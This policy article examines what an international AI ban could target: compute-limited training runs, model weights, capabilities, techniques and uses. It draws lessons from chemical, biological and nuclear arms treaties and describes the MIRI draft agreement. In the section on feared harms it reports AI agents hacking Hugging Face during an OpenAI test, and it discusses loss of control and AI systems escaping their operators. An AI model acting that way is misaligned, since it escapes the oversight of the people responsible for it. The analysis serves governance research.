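# What an international AI ban could prohibit: training runs, model weights, capabilities, techniques and uses

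## The choice a drafter faces and the terms it uses

An international ban on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a treaty in which states promise not to build, hold or use some kinds of AI system, and to stop people and companies on their territory from doing so. The ban cannot cover all AI, because the term includes spam filters and chess programs as well as the large general-purpose models that worry governments. Drafters therefore have to define the banned AI in words that an inspector in one country and a lawyer in another would apply in the same way. This is harder for AI than for missiles, because all AI is made with chips, data and arithmetic, and a company training a dangerous model does much the same things, on the same machines, as one training a harmless model.

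As of December 2026, no treaty bans the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted one, and MIRI's *Summary* describes it article by article. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti calls on governments to act at once. By contrast, President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). Many governments hold positions between these two. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders and ministers asked for testing before release, common standards and possibly a new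 international institution, but not for a ban.

### What a ban has to contain

The object of prohibition is the thing or activity that a treaty bans. An AI treaty has six main candidates: training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, the files that hold a trained model, specified dangerous capabilities, artificial superintelligence by name, techniques (including the automation of AI research itself), and uses. Artificial superintelligence here means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, though drafts differ on the wording.

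The drafter then has to decide whether the treaty forbids developing, possessing, transferring or using the object. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty against chemical arms, covers all four acts. A drafter could copy that list, but bans on different acts can have different limits when the object is software. A ban on use leaves the file in place, so someone could still use it later. A ban on possession covers the file, but a state that has deleted its copies has no reliable way to prove this to a rival. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A ban on development avoids that problem but doesn't cover what developers have already built. Companies train most frontier models, so a treaty that binds only states' own conduct would leave out the main developers unless it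 also required each state not to permit the banned activity within its jurisdiction.

A trigger is a measurable fact that makes a rule apply to a given case. The usual trigger is the amount of computation used in training. Many proposals set a monitoring threshold, above which the developer must report the run or submit to inspection, and a higher prohibition threshold, above which the run is illegal. The MIRI draft, for instance, sets these at 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

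Training computation is an easily measured proxy for danger. More of it tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model may be more dangerous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, found that most of them rely on this reasoning, while some researchers point out that the link between computation and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature. If that link or the one between capability and danger weakens, even an accurate count of computation will stop tracking the danger.

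Exceptions come last in the text, but much of a ban's effect depends on them. Some depend on purpose. The MIRI draft, for example, would let inspectors authorise specialised runs for narrow safety or medical ends. Others depend on who builds the model. Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would reserve the largest models for a single international laboratory. An exception for purpose requires inspectors to judge what a model is for, which is difficult when the same model can do many things. An exception for a named institution is easy to check, but it allows a powerful system to exist, and the treaty then depends on that institution to keep it safe.

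A drafter can test any candidate object of a ban with five questions. Does it cover systems unlike today's, including ones nobody has thought of? Does it correspond to the harm? Can an inspector check compliance before the harm occurs? Will the definition stay valid as the technology changes? Does it leave permitted activity alone?

### From chips to use

An AI system comes into being over months, and each candidate object takes hold at a different point.

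| Stage | What happens | Candidate object |
|---|---|---|
| Research | People, and increasingly AI systems, find better ways to train models | Techniques and automated research |
| Chips | Factories produce AI chips and companies install them in data centres | Usually none: inspectors count chips in order to enforce other rules |
| First training run | A large cluster computes for weeks or months | Training runs above a compute limit |
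| Weights | The developer holds the result as a file | Possession, release or transfer of weights |
| Post-training | Further training changes the model's behaviour and skills | Training runs, if the limit counts this stage |
| Evaluation | Testers measure what the model can do | Specified capabilities |
| Deployment and use | People and other programs run the model | Uses |

Superintelligence has no row of its own in the table because it is a result, which a developer might reach through a large training run, post-training, or some method not yet invented. A drafter who names it in a clause still has to choose the stage at which inspectors would look.

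Chips matter because they are physical objects and their supply depends on a few companies. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from one supplier, ASML. A treaty can leave chips legal and still require states to declare where they are.

The arithmetic that chips do is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s is a rate per second, so a clause that confuses them is confusing a distance with a speed. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rate of NVIDIA's widely used H100, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at full speed, though real runs fall short of full speed. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first of which was GPT-4.

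During the first training run, the developer's program gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to improve its predictions. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are the model weights. They determine what the model does, and anyone can copy them like any other file. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a consumer disk. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about that much space.

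In an open-weight release, the developer publishes this file for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot has done with its Kimi models. The developer can then no longer refuse a user or switch the model off, as a company can when it keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model only through a website.

Post-training is further training after the first large run. That run teaches a model to continue text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers so that it answers instead. They can also add skills, for example by letting the model attempt programming problems and reinforcing the attempts that work. A drafter who sets a compute limit has to decide whether post-training counts toward it. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about this. If it doesn't count, a developer can take an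 existing model that no rule covered and keep improving it with no limit on the compute used.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company might send a million questions to a competitor's model through the ordinary paid service, save the answers, and train a smaller model to imitate them. The stronger model's weights never leave the competitor's servers, so a ban on transferring weights would not apply, even though the smaller model has gained some of the stronger model's capability.

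Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of capability over time. If a better method cuts the requirement to a tenth, a model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP needs 10²⁴, and a limit set between the two no longer covers it.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Testers might give it questions about laboratory work with viruses, or a computer to break into. The result depends partly on how hard they try to draw the ability out, and Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording the prompts can change scores a great deal. They also discuss the researcher Righetti's argument that failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help a novice make a pathogen, but a pass does not show that it can, since making one takes more than answering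 questions. Banning a capability is also difficult because, as Barnett points out, nobody currently knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Testers who examine the finished model therefore find a violation only after the banned capability exists.

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, without changing its weights. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, the reply comes from inference. Inference takes far less computing power than training. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. An inspector looking for forbidden training would look for a site the size of a large industrial plant, but forbidden inference could be running in a back office. Barnett warns that this difference, which depends on how AI is currently built, may become less clear. Models already perform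 better on hard problems when they run for longer, so some of the capability that a treaty is meant to limit may come from computation that a limit on training doesn't count.

### How the feared harm decides the object

People who want a prohibition do not all fear the same thing, and a good part of the disagreement over objects starts there.

If a drafter is worried that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, the harm requires a person with bad intentions and a model that can help. The drafter will therefore focus on what models can do and who can get them, and will want to prohibit specified capabilities, the release of weights, or the use itself. A compute limit suits this purpose less well, because a small model trained only on biological data might give real help with a pathogen while staying far below any limit designed for general-purpose models. Exceptions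 are fairly easy to make, because a vetted public laboratory that studies pathogens is not the kind of user the drafter is worried about.

The fear of losing control is that an AI system will act against the wishes of the people running it and that they will be unable to stop it. This could happen without anyone intending harm, and before the system is released. In the summer of 2026 AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. The president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, had such incidents in mind when he called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, alongside licensing and liability (Aguirre (2026), *Statement*). A treaty that applied only from the day of public release would not have covered the Hugging Face case. Drafters with this fear therefore focus on training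 runs and research, which come before release. Barnett's paper covers systems well before they can do such harm themselves. It counts as catastrophically dangerous any system that could do large-scale harm directly, any that could substantially help to build such a system, and any that someone could modify into either.

The case for acting so early is that once a dangerous model exists, containing it means watching every cluster able to run it, including small ones, which Barnett thinks may prove prohibitively difficult. The case against is that an early ban catches models that would never have hurt anyone, because of a danger whose likelihood and nearness experts dispute. The choice depends largely on whether governments could still step in later. People who think they could, because developers will keep their models secure and monitoring will improve, have reason to prefer a later and more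 exact prohibition, while people who doubt it will accept the loss of some harmless models. If the fear is that a system will escape its operators, an exception for government laboratories makes little sense, since government ownership would not make such a system safer.

A drafter concerned with rights would look to the other end of the table, because the harm lies in what someone does to a person with the system, such as tracking them by their face, scoring them, or letting a machine decide to kill them. The same image-recognition model might sort holiday photographs or pick out protesters, so the object of the ban has to be the use. The most advanced international effort of this kind concerns weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged states to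 start negotiating a binding instrument that November. The forum's sponsors included the UN human rights office and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

States with different fears can sign the same agreement, but it will not protect them equally. A government worried about facial recognition would gain almost nothing from a compute limit, because the models that recognise faces are far too small to reach it.

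## How existing arms treaties define what they ban

The diplomats who negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention had a problem much like the one facing drafters of an AI ban. Many chemicals that can kill people are also raw materials for plastics, medicines or pesticides, and the same plant can often make both weapons and civilian products. The diplomats also knew that a list of the poisons of 1993 would go out of date as soon as someone invented a new one. The definition they wrote is the most developed in arms control. Other treaties define what they ban by its purpose, by a number or by its design, or use a term they leave undefined, and each method has a different weakness.

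### Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines three things as chemical weapons, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to make them), munitions specifically designed to cause harm through those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. A state that stores a toxic chemical and the empty shells designed for it in separate buildings therefore has chemical weapons in both.

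A toxic chemical is any chemical that, "through its chemical action on life processes", can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The requirement of chemical action excludes explosives, which kill by blast, and the limit to people and animals excludes weedkillers, unless someone uses them to poison people. Origin and method of production make no difference, so ricin counts whether it comes from castor beans or a laboratory.

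Toxicity doesn't make a chemical a weapon if its holder intends it for a "purpose not prohibited". Article II permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful ends
- protection against toxic chemicals
- military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the convention does not list forbidden purposes. Any purpose outside the four permitted groups is forbidden, including ones the negotiators never imagined. If the convention had listed forbidden purposes instead, any that the negotiators forgot would have been legal.

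Intent is hard to prove and easy to lie about, so the exception applies only if the types and quantities of the chemical fit the stated purpose. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Fundamental Provisions*, describes this condition as an objective safeguard against abuse of the intent element. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but police may not use nerve gas to recapture escaped prisoners because it is the wrong type of chemical, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a few grams of a nerve agent but not a tank of it.

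Under the rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless its holder holds it for a permitted purpose and both the type and the quantity fit that purpose.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a narrower rule for delivery hardware than for chemicals. Without it, almost any gun or aeroplane could count as a chemical weapon. The U.S. government reads the treaty as excluding artillery and aircraft that could deliver chemicals but have other functions, and shells that can also spread smoke, unless they were specifically designed for toxic chemicals. The OPCW's public summary is broader and counts dual-use items as chemical weapons whenever someone intends to use them that way. The U.S. reading is closer to the treaty's words, since the intent test appears only in the part about chemicals.

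The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapons production facility by the chemicals it makes and by numerical thresholds, so nobody has to prove the owner's intent. A plant qualifies if its final stage makes a chemical on the treaty's list of the most dangerous chemicals, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in that state. The definition excludes plants with a capacity below one tonne and those that make such chemicals only as unavoidable by-products, up to three per cent of total output. Each state may also run one small facility for purposes such as medical research and protection.

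### What the schedules are for

Inspectors cannot visit every place that holds a toxic chemical, so an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention lists, in three schedules, the chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. The annex includes a warning that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reproduces that warning and the criteria for each schedule, which consider both a chemical's danger and its commercial use.

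| List | Use for permitted purposes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin, VX, ricin |
| Schedule 2 | Exists, but not in large commercial quantities | BZ (an incapacitating agent), thiodiglycol (an ingredient of mustard gas) |
| Schedule 3 | May be in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |
| No schedule | Anything from none to enormous | Chlorine |

The definition and the schedules also have different amendment rules. According to India's National Authority, changing the treaty's articles requires a special conference at which a majority of all member states vote in favour and none vote against. The schedules can be amended faster, so that they can keep up with chemistry. An AI treaty could likewise put a stable definition in the main text and adjustable figures in an annex.

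The risk is that officials start to treat the treaty's schedules, which list specific chemicals and chemical families, as the definition of a chemical weapon. The U.S. government predicted that most states would look mainly to the schedules to decide what counts as a weapon. Kelle (2022), a former OPCW policy officer, explains in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that a chemist can compare a molecule with a description of a chemical family, but many of the people who enforce the treaty are not chemists and find a list easier to use.

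### Chlorine and the Novichok agents

Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect water, and factories use it to make plastics. German troops released it at Ypres in 1915, and the OPCW lists it among the choking agents, which fill the lungs with fluid. Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, although phosgene, another choking agent, is on Schedule 3.

Chlorine always meets the definition of a toxic chemical, but a tank of it on the way to a waterworks is not a weapon, because the purpose is permitted and the type and quantity suit that purpose. The same tank becomes a weapon if soldiers load it onto a helicopter to drop on a town. An inspector could not distinguish the two cases with a chemical sensor, because the substance is the same.

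The definition works well for chlorine as a matter of law, but it is little help to inspectors. Routine inspections cover plants that work with scheduled chemicals or make certain organic (carbon-based) chemicals, and chlorine is neither. A violation may go undetected until someone uses the gas.

According to reports long available in the open literature, Soviet scientists had studied a group of nerve agents called Novichoks. In March 2018, someone used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. A second poisoning nearby that June killed one person. Britain held Russia responsible, and Russia denied it. As Kelle recounts, the agent was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules at the time. It still counted as a chemical weapon because it was toxic and assassination is not a purpose the treaty permits.

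Adding the agents to Schedule 1 was slow, even by the faster route. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a formal proposal in October 2018, and Russia followed with its own. The OPCW's Executive Council accepted the joint proposal and rejected Russia's, and both decisions drew objections. After Russia dropped one contested group of chemicals, the member states adopted both proposals in November 2019. According to the OPCW (2019), the changes would take effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal.

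Anyone who writes a schedule must choose how broadly to define what it covers, and the two proposals differ widely on this. The joint proposal described two families of molecules, each with four positions that can vary. Kelle calculates that each family contains about 3 × 10¹¹ molecules if rings and salts are ignored, and that including them removes any limit. Two of the positions can each hold a hydrogen atom or any of 879 side chains with one to ten carbon atoms, which gives 880 options each. The other two form a pair with 386,760 combinations, so the total is 880 × 880 × 386,760. Russia's proposal for the same two families covered only seven molecules. Critics of the broad version pointed out that it might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity and that two families might not be enough.

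The second criticism soon proved right. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither. The general purpose criterion also covered this agent. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however sophisticated.

The treaty applied, but that did not establish who was responsible. Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia in October 2021, and Russia sent back documents that did not answer them. When Kelle wrote, no state had requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool. Kelle recommends that states formally reaffirm that the criterion applies to more than war between states.

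### What toxicity does, and what it cannot do alone

Toxicity, the harm a substance does to a living body, gives the definition a single property that very different substances share. Chlorine is an element, sarin is a small synthetic molecule and ricin is a large protein from a plant. Any description of their structure or manufacture broad enough to cover all three would also cover many harmless substances.

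The chemicals banned by the Chemical Weapons Convention share one property, toxicity, which is also the source of their harm. An army could evade a ban based on a proxy, such as storage in steel cylinders, by switching to plastic ones. But making a poison less toxic to evade the convention would also make it a worse weapon. Because the definition is based on toxicity, it also covers agents that nobody has invented yet. The U.S. government says the intention is to ban all toxic chemicals, "known and unknown, and future", that permitted purposes cannot justify.

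A laboratory can measure a chemical's toxicity before anyone uses it, but it needs a sample or at least reliable data. When the OPCW asked its Scientific Advisory Board about new nerve agents in 2018, the board could find no verifiable data on the toxicity of the Novichok agents. The definition had covered these agents for two decades, but throughout that time inspectors had no confirmed facts with which to assess them.

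The Chemical Weapons Convention separates a chemical's toxicity from the purpose for which someone holds it, so its drafters could permit some uses of toxic chemicals without claiming that the chemicals are safe. For example, police may use riot control agents such as tear gas, but states may not use the same agents as a method of warfare.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxicity determines which chemicals need a justification, and purpose, type and quantity determine whether the justification is good enough. A ban on all toxic chemicals would be unworkable because it would outlaw chlorine and many medicines. Nitrogen mustard HN2, for example, is on the convention's Schedule 1 but was also one of the first chemotherapy drugs. An AI treaty that used a counterpart to toxicity would also need equivalents for purpose, type and quantity.

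### Purpose without a harmful property

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies almost entirely on purpose to define what it bans. It prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes, along with weapons designed to deliver them for hostile ends. The chemical treaty's drafters later used a similar phrase, but they also defined "toxic chemical". The biological treaty has no equivalent definition of a biological agent, so its clause, taken literally, applies even to baker's yeast, which is legal because baking is a peaceful purpose.

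The wording of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has continued to cover new technology. In 1986, when genetic engineering was a new concern, the member states agreed that the ban covered it. A document from the BWC Seventh Review Conference repeats that Article I applies to all relevant developments, in the life sciences and in other fields. It also treats use for non-peaceful purposes as effectively a violation. The states had reason to spell this out because Article I covers development, production and possession but doesn't mention use.

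Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to check because the convention has no schedules, no inspectorate and no agreed way to examine a state's justification for holding an agent. Quantity is also weaker evidence of compliance than it is for chemicals. A laboratory with one legitimate vial of bacteria can quickly grow a large stock, and software is even easier to copy.

### A term left undefined

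The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. The treaty is still not in force, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026).

The omission was deliberate. According to *Article I*, a U.S. analysis of the clause that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, American negotiators decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. They relied instead on a shared understanding of what remained legal, such as computer modelling, reactors and "subcritical" experiments, in which nuclear material never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fusion experiments that set off tiny fuel pellets with lasers were also acceptable, based on a 1975 U.S. statement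 that a vessel contains the energy without damage.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define "nuclear explosion." States understand it to ban every nuclear explosion with a yield above zero. This is the treaty's best-known limit, but it isn't in the text, and the Arms Control Association traces it to the record of the negotiations. Leaving the term undefined was workable because a nuclear explosion is a distinct physical event and the negotiating states had a common understanding of it. Drafters of an AI ban who have neither advantage would be leaving whoever interprets the treaty later to decide what it prohibits.

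Even so, a limit of zero is hard to enforce, because a very small test looks much like a permitted experiment. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. One way to hide a test is to set off the device in a large underground cavity, so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The United States recently imitated such a "decoupled" test by blowing up a tunnel with conventional explosives, to learn how to detect one, according to Trevithick (2026) in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. The dispute over the alleged Russian and Chinese tests is mostly about what happened and only partly about what the words mean, so a better definition would not have prevented it.

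The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty refused to make an exception for peaceful purposes. Some states hoped to use nuclear explosions for peaceful ends, and China wanted to keep that option for much of the talks. The treaty rules it out by banning "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests. That wording comes from the 1963 test ban, whose negotiators recognised that any nuclear explosion could teach its maker something of military value. An exception for purpose is safe only if the permitted activity does not produce what the treaty is meant to prevent. This mostly holds for chemicals, since using them to disinfect water gives an army no military benefit.

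The treaty bans tests but still allows nearly everything that leads up to them. Delegations rejected a proposal to ban test preparations because they considered it unnecessary, too hard to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. The United States also objected because it wanted to keep the ability to resume testing if it ever left the treaty.

### A limit at 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, bans underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. It is the closest precedent for a compute limit in AI.

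The 150-kiloton limit had a military rationale. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* explains that it stopped both countries from testing weapons beyond a fraction of a megaton, and that both had run many larger tests in the 1960s. But there was no physical reason to choose exactly 150. A negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegations put off choosing a number until the two leaders met, and expected something like 100, 200 or 300.

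Measuring the yield was difficult too. Each side estimated it from seismic waves, but explosions of the same size produce different signals depending on the rock's density and water content. The treaty therefore confined tests to declared sites, and the parties agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of some tests so that each side could work out how signals related to yields. Weapon designers also could not predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations.

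None of this satisfied the U.S. Senate, where the treaty stalled during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to a Michael Krepon post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The treaty came into force only in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed, although both sides had announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the Joint Verification Experiments, in which the two countries tried out their measuring methods together, with ending the deadlock.

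The final rules allow on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and a more direct measurement of the shock wave above 50, both well below the limit of 150. This places the monitoring thresholds below the prohibition threshold. If inspections began only at 150 kilotons, a state planning a 200-kiloton test could declare it as 140 and have no inspectors present.

A treaty limiting only nuclear weapon tests would have been easy to evade, since a state could call its test a peaceful explosion. The Ford administration held the treaty back from the Senate until a companion agreement on peaceful explosions was ready, explaining in *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* that the first would have been incomplete without the second. The companion treaty sets the same limit of 150 kilotons for a single explosion and, according to FAS, a combined limit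 of 1,500 kilotons for a group of explosions. Any threshold needs a similar rule for combined totals, or people will split a large activity into smaller ones that each stay under the limit.

### Definitions by design and by performance

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, whether this is their only combat function or one of several. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the wording let them continue. The protocol also exempts blindness that is a side effect of legitimate use.

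A design test protects permitted activity well, but it makes a laser's legality depend on what its makers intended. Two lasers of equal power can do the same damage to an eye, but a laser is banned only if it was designed to blind people. An inspector would need the design documents or would have to infer the intention from features that have no other use. The test is harder still to apply to something designed for no particular task, such as a general-purpose AI model.

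The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export arrangement rather than a treaty, defines what it restricts by performance. Seven governments set it up in 1987. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was enough to matter in a regional war. An exporter could try to avoid the threshold by advertising a lighter load or a shorter range, so under the guidelines members assess what the missile could do if its owner traded payload for fuel.

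Engineers can calculate these figures before a sale, and they apply to any design. But they are a proxy for the ability to deliver a nuclear weapon, and they have become a worse one over time. The limit stayed the same, but large surveillance drones came to exceed it, even though they are too slow to be a good substitute for a ballistic missile. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour more leniently.

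### The five tests as a checklist

None of these definitions does well on all five tests. The chemical weapons treaty comes closest, though its definition is little help to inspectors dealing with chlorine. A drafter can apply the tests to each possible target of an AI ban as follows.

1. Unlike and future cases: try the definition on two systems that work in different ways and on one that nobody has built. If the last would need an amendment, estimate how long that would take and what could happen in the meantime.
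2. Harm: look for something harmless that the clause bans and something harmful that it misses. Then ask whether a developer could comply with the clause and still produce the danger.
3. Early checking: write down what the inspector would measure, where, how accurately, and how much cooperation this would need from the state under inspection. A clause about intent needs a second condition that someone can count or observe.
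4. Changing technology: a number that measures the harm itself will last longer than one that measures today's way of producing it. If the text uses the second kind, it should name who can change the number and by what procedure.
5. Permitted activity: list the companies, hospitals and laboratories that would need an exception, and check whether the exception would also give them, or a state that controls them, the very thing that the treaty is meant to prevent.

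## Prohibiting training runs above a compute limit

A ban on large training runs limits how much computation can be used to train a model. In the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, each state promises not to carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. The ban applies without anyone having to show that the resulting model would be dangerous. A company planning to train a translation tool with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need an exemption. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would need approval but would not be prohibited, whatever the model was for.

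*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the text of the agreement and a commentary on each article. Purpose hardly matters under this agreement, though it decides a great deal under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The parties are to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so good intentions are no defence.

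### Why drafters count computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but a model's capabilities are unknown until after training, while a developer knows in advance roughly how much computation a run will take. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a plan for a worldwide pause, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) give another reason not to rely on tests. Testers look for dangers they have thought of, so a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in a way nobody tested for.

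Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the most detailed case for the measure. Computation is easy to calculate, and a regulator can estimate it before a run starts. A cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing their data or code. Cost also rises with computation. They estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and those for 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a limit in that range would not affect students and small firms.

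The main argument for a compute limit is that models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training computation increases, in patterns known as scaling laws. As long as the training method stays the same, a developer can only get under the limit by accepting a weaker model. A limit based on a test score would be easier to get around, because a developer could lower the score without making the model much less capable.

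Computation is less closely linked to danger, and Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk. One reason is that abilities can appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and not from the models themselves.

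Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to work as a first filter that picks out models for regulators to examine more closely. They do not conclude that governments should ban large runs. They think a crude measure should have mild consequences, and that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. The MIRI draft, by contrast, bans runs above a threshold lower than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU only starts to require risk assessments.

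MIRI replies that examining the finished model is a sensible second stage only if a dangerous model can still be contained at that point, which it doubts. A drafter who shares that doubt needs a rule that applies before training, when the amount of computation is the best measure available, though a crude one.

### Estimating the computation in a run

For a language model, a drafter can estimate training computation with one line of arithmetic:

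training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. To process one token, the program multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some smaller calculations.

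The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give 3 × 10²⁴. The run therefore used about three times as much compute as the MIRI draft would allow.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it uses only 37 billion of them, called the active parameters, to process each token. Putting the total into the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. A treaty annex that explains the calculation has to specify which number to use.

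The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, roughly double that of DeepSeek-V3 but still below 10²⁵.

The second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, then reducing the result to account for the time they spent waiting. Heim and Koessler give the example of one NVIDIA A100, an older chip that can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed. An inspector can compare the estimates from the two methods. If a developer declares a small model but the chips ran for three times as long as that model needed, the developer would have to explain the difference.

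So far, regulators have mostly had to trust developers' figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what chips could report about their own use, found that no existing rule comes with an independent technical way to check the reported number. There is also no agreed standard for what that number should include. According to the law journal article, published estimates usually cover only the final large run, leaving out earlier test runs and post-training. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little, because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year and small errors made little difference. That is reasonable for a reporting rule, but under a prohibition, a developer at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have a strong reason to dispute the method.

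Accidental breaches of a compute limit should be rarer than breaches of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, because training happens in small steps, the developer's software counts them, and the developer can stop at any step.

### What the MIRI draft requires

The draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Both would sit on its first Executive Council as the only members, each with a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, restrict some research, and pressure states that ignored the halt, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only once researchers had a record of solving the problem of AI control and governments had dealt with other risks, such as misuse.

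Article IV, on training, does not restrict runs below 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must file a report before training begins that includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

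Another version of the article appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for stopping superintelligence. In that version, 30 days of silence from the inspecting agency counts as approval, although the agency can keep extending the deadline. The difference matters because in the version with two signatures, either government could block a rival's run, or a harmless university project, by not replying.

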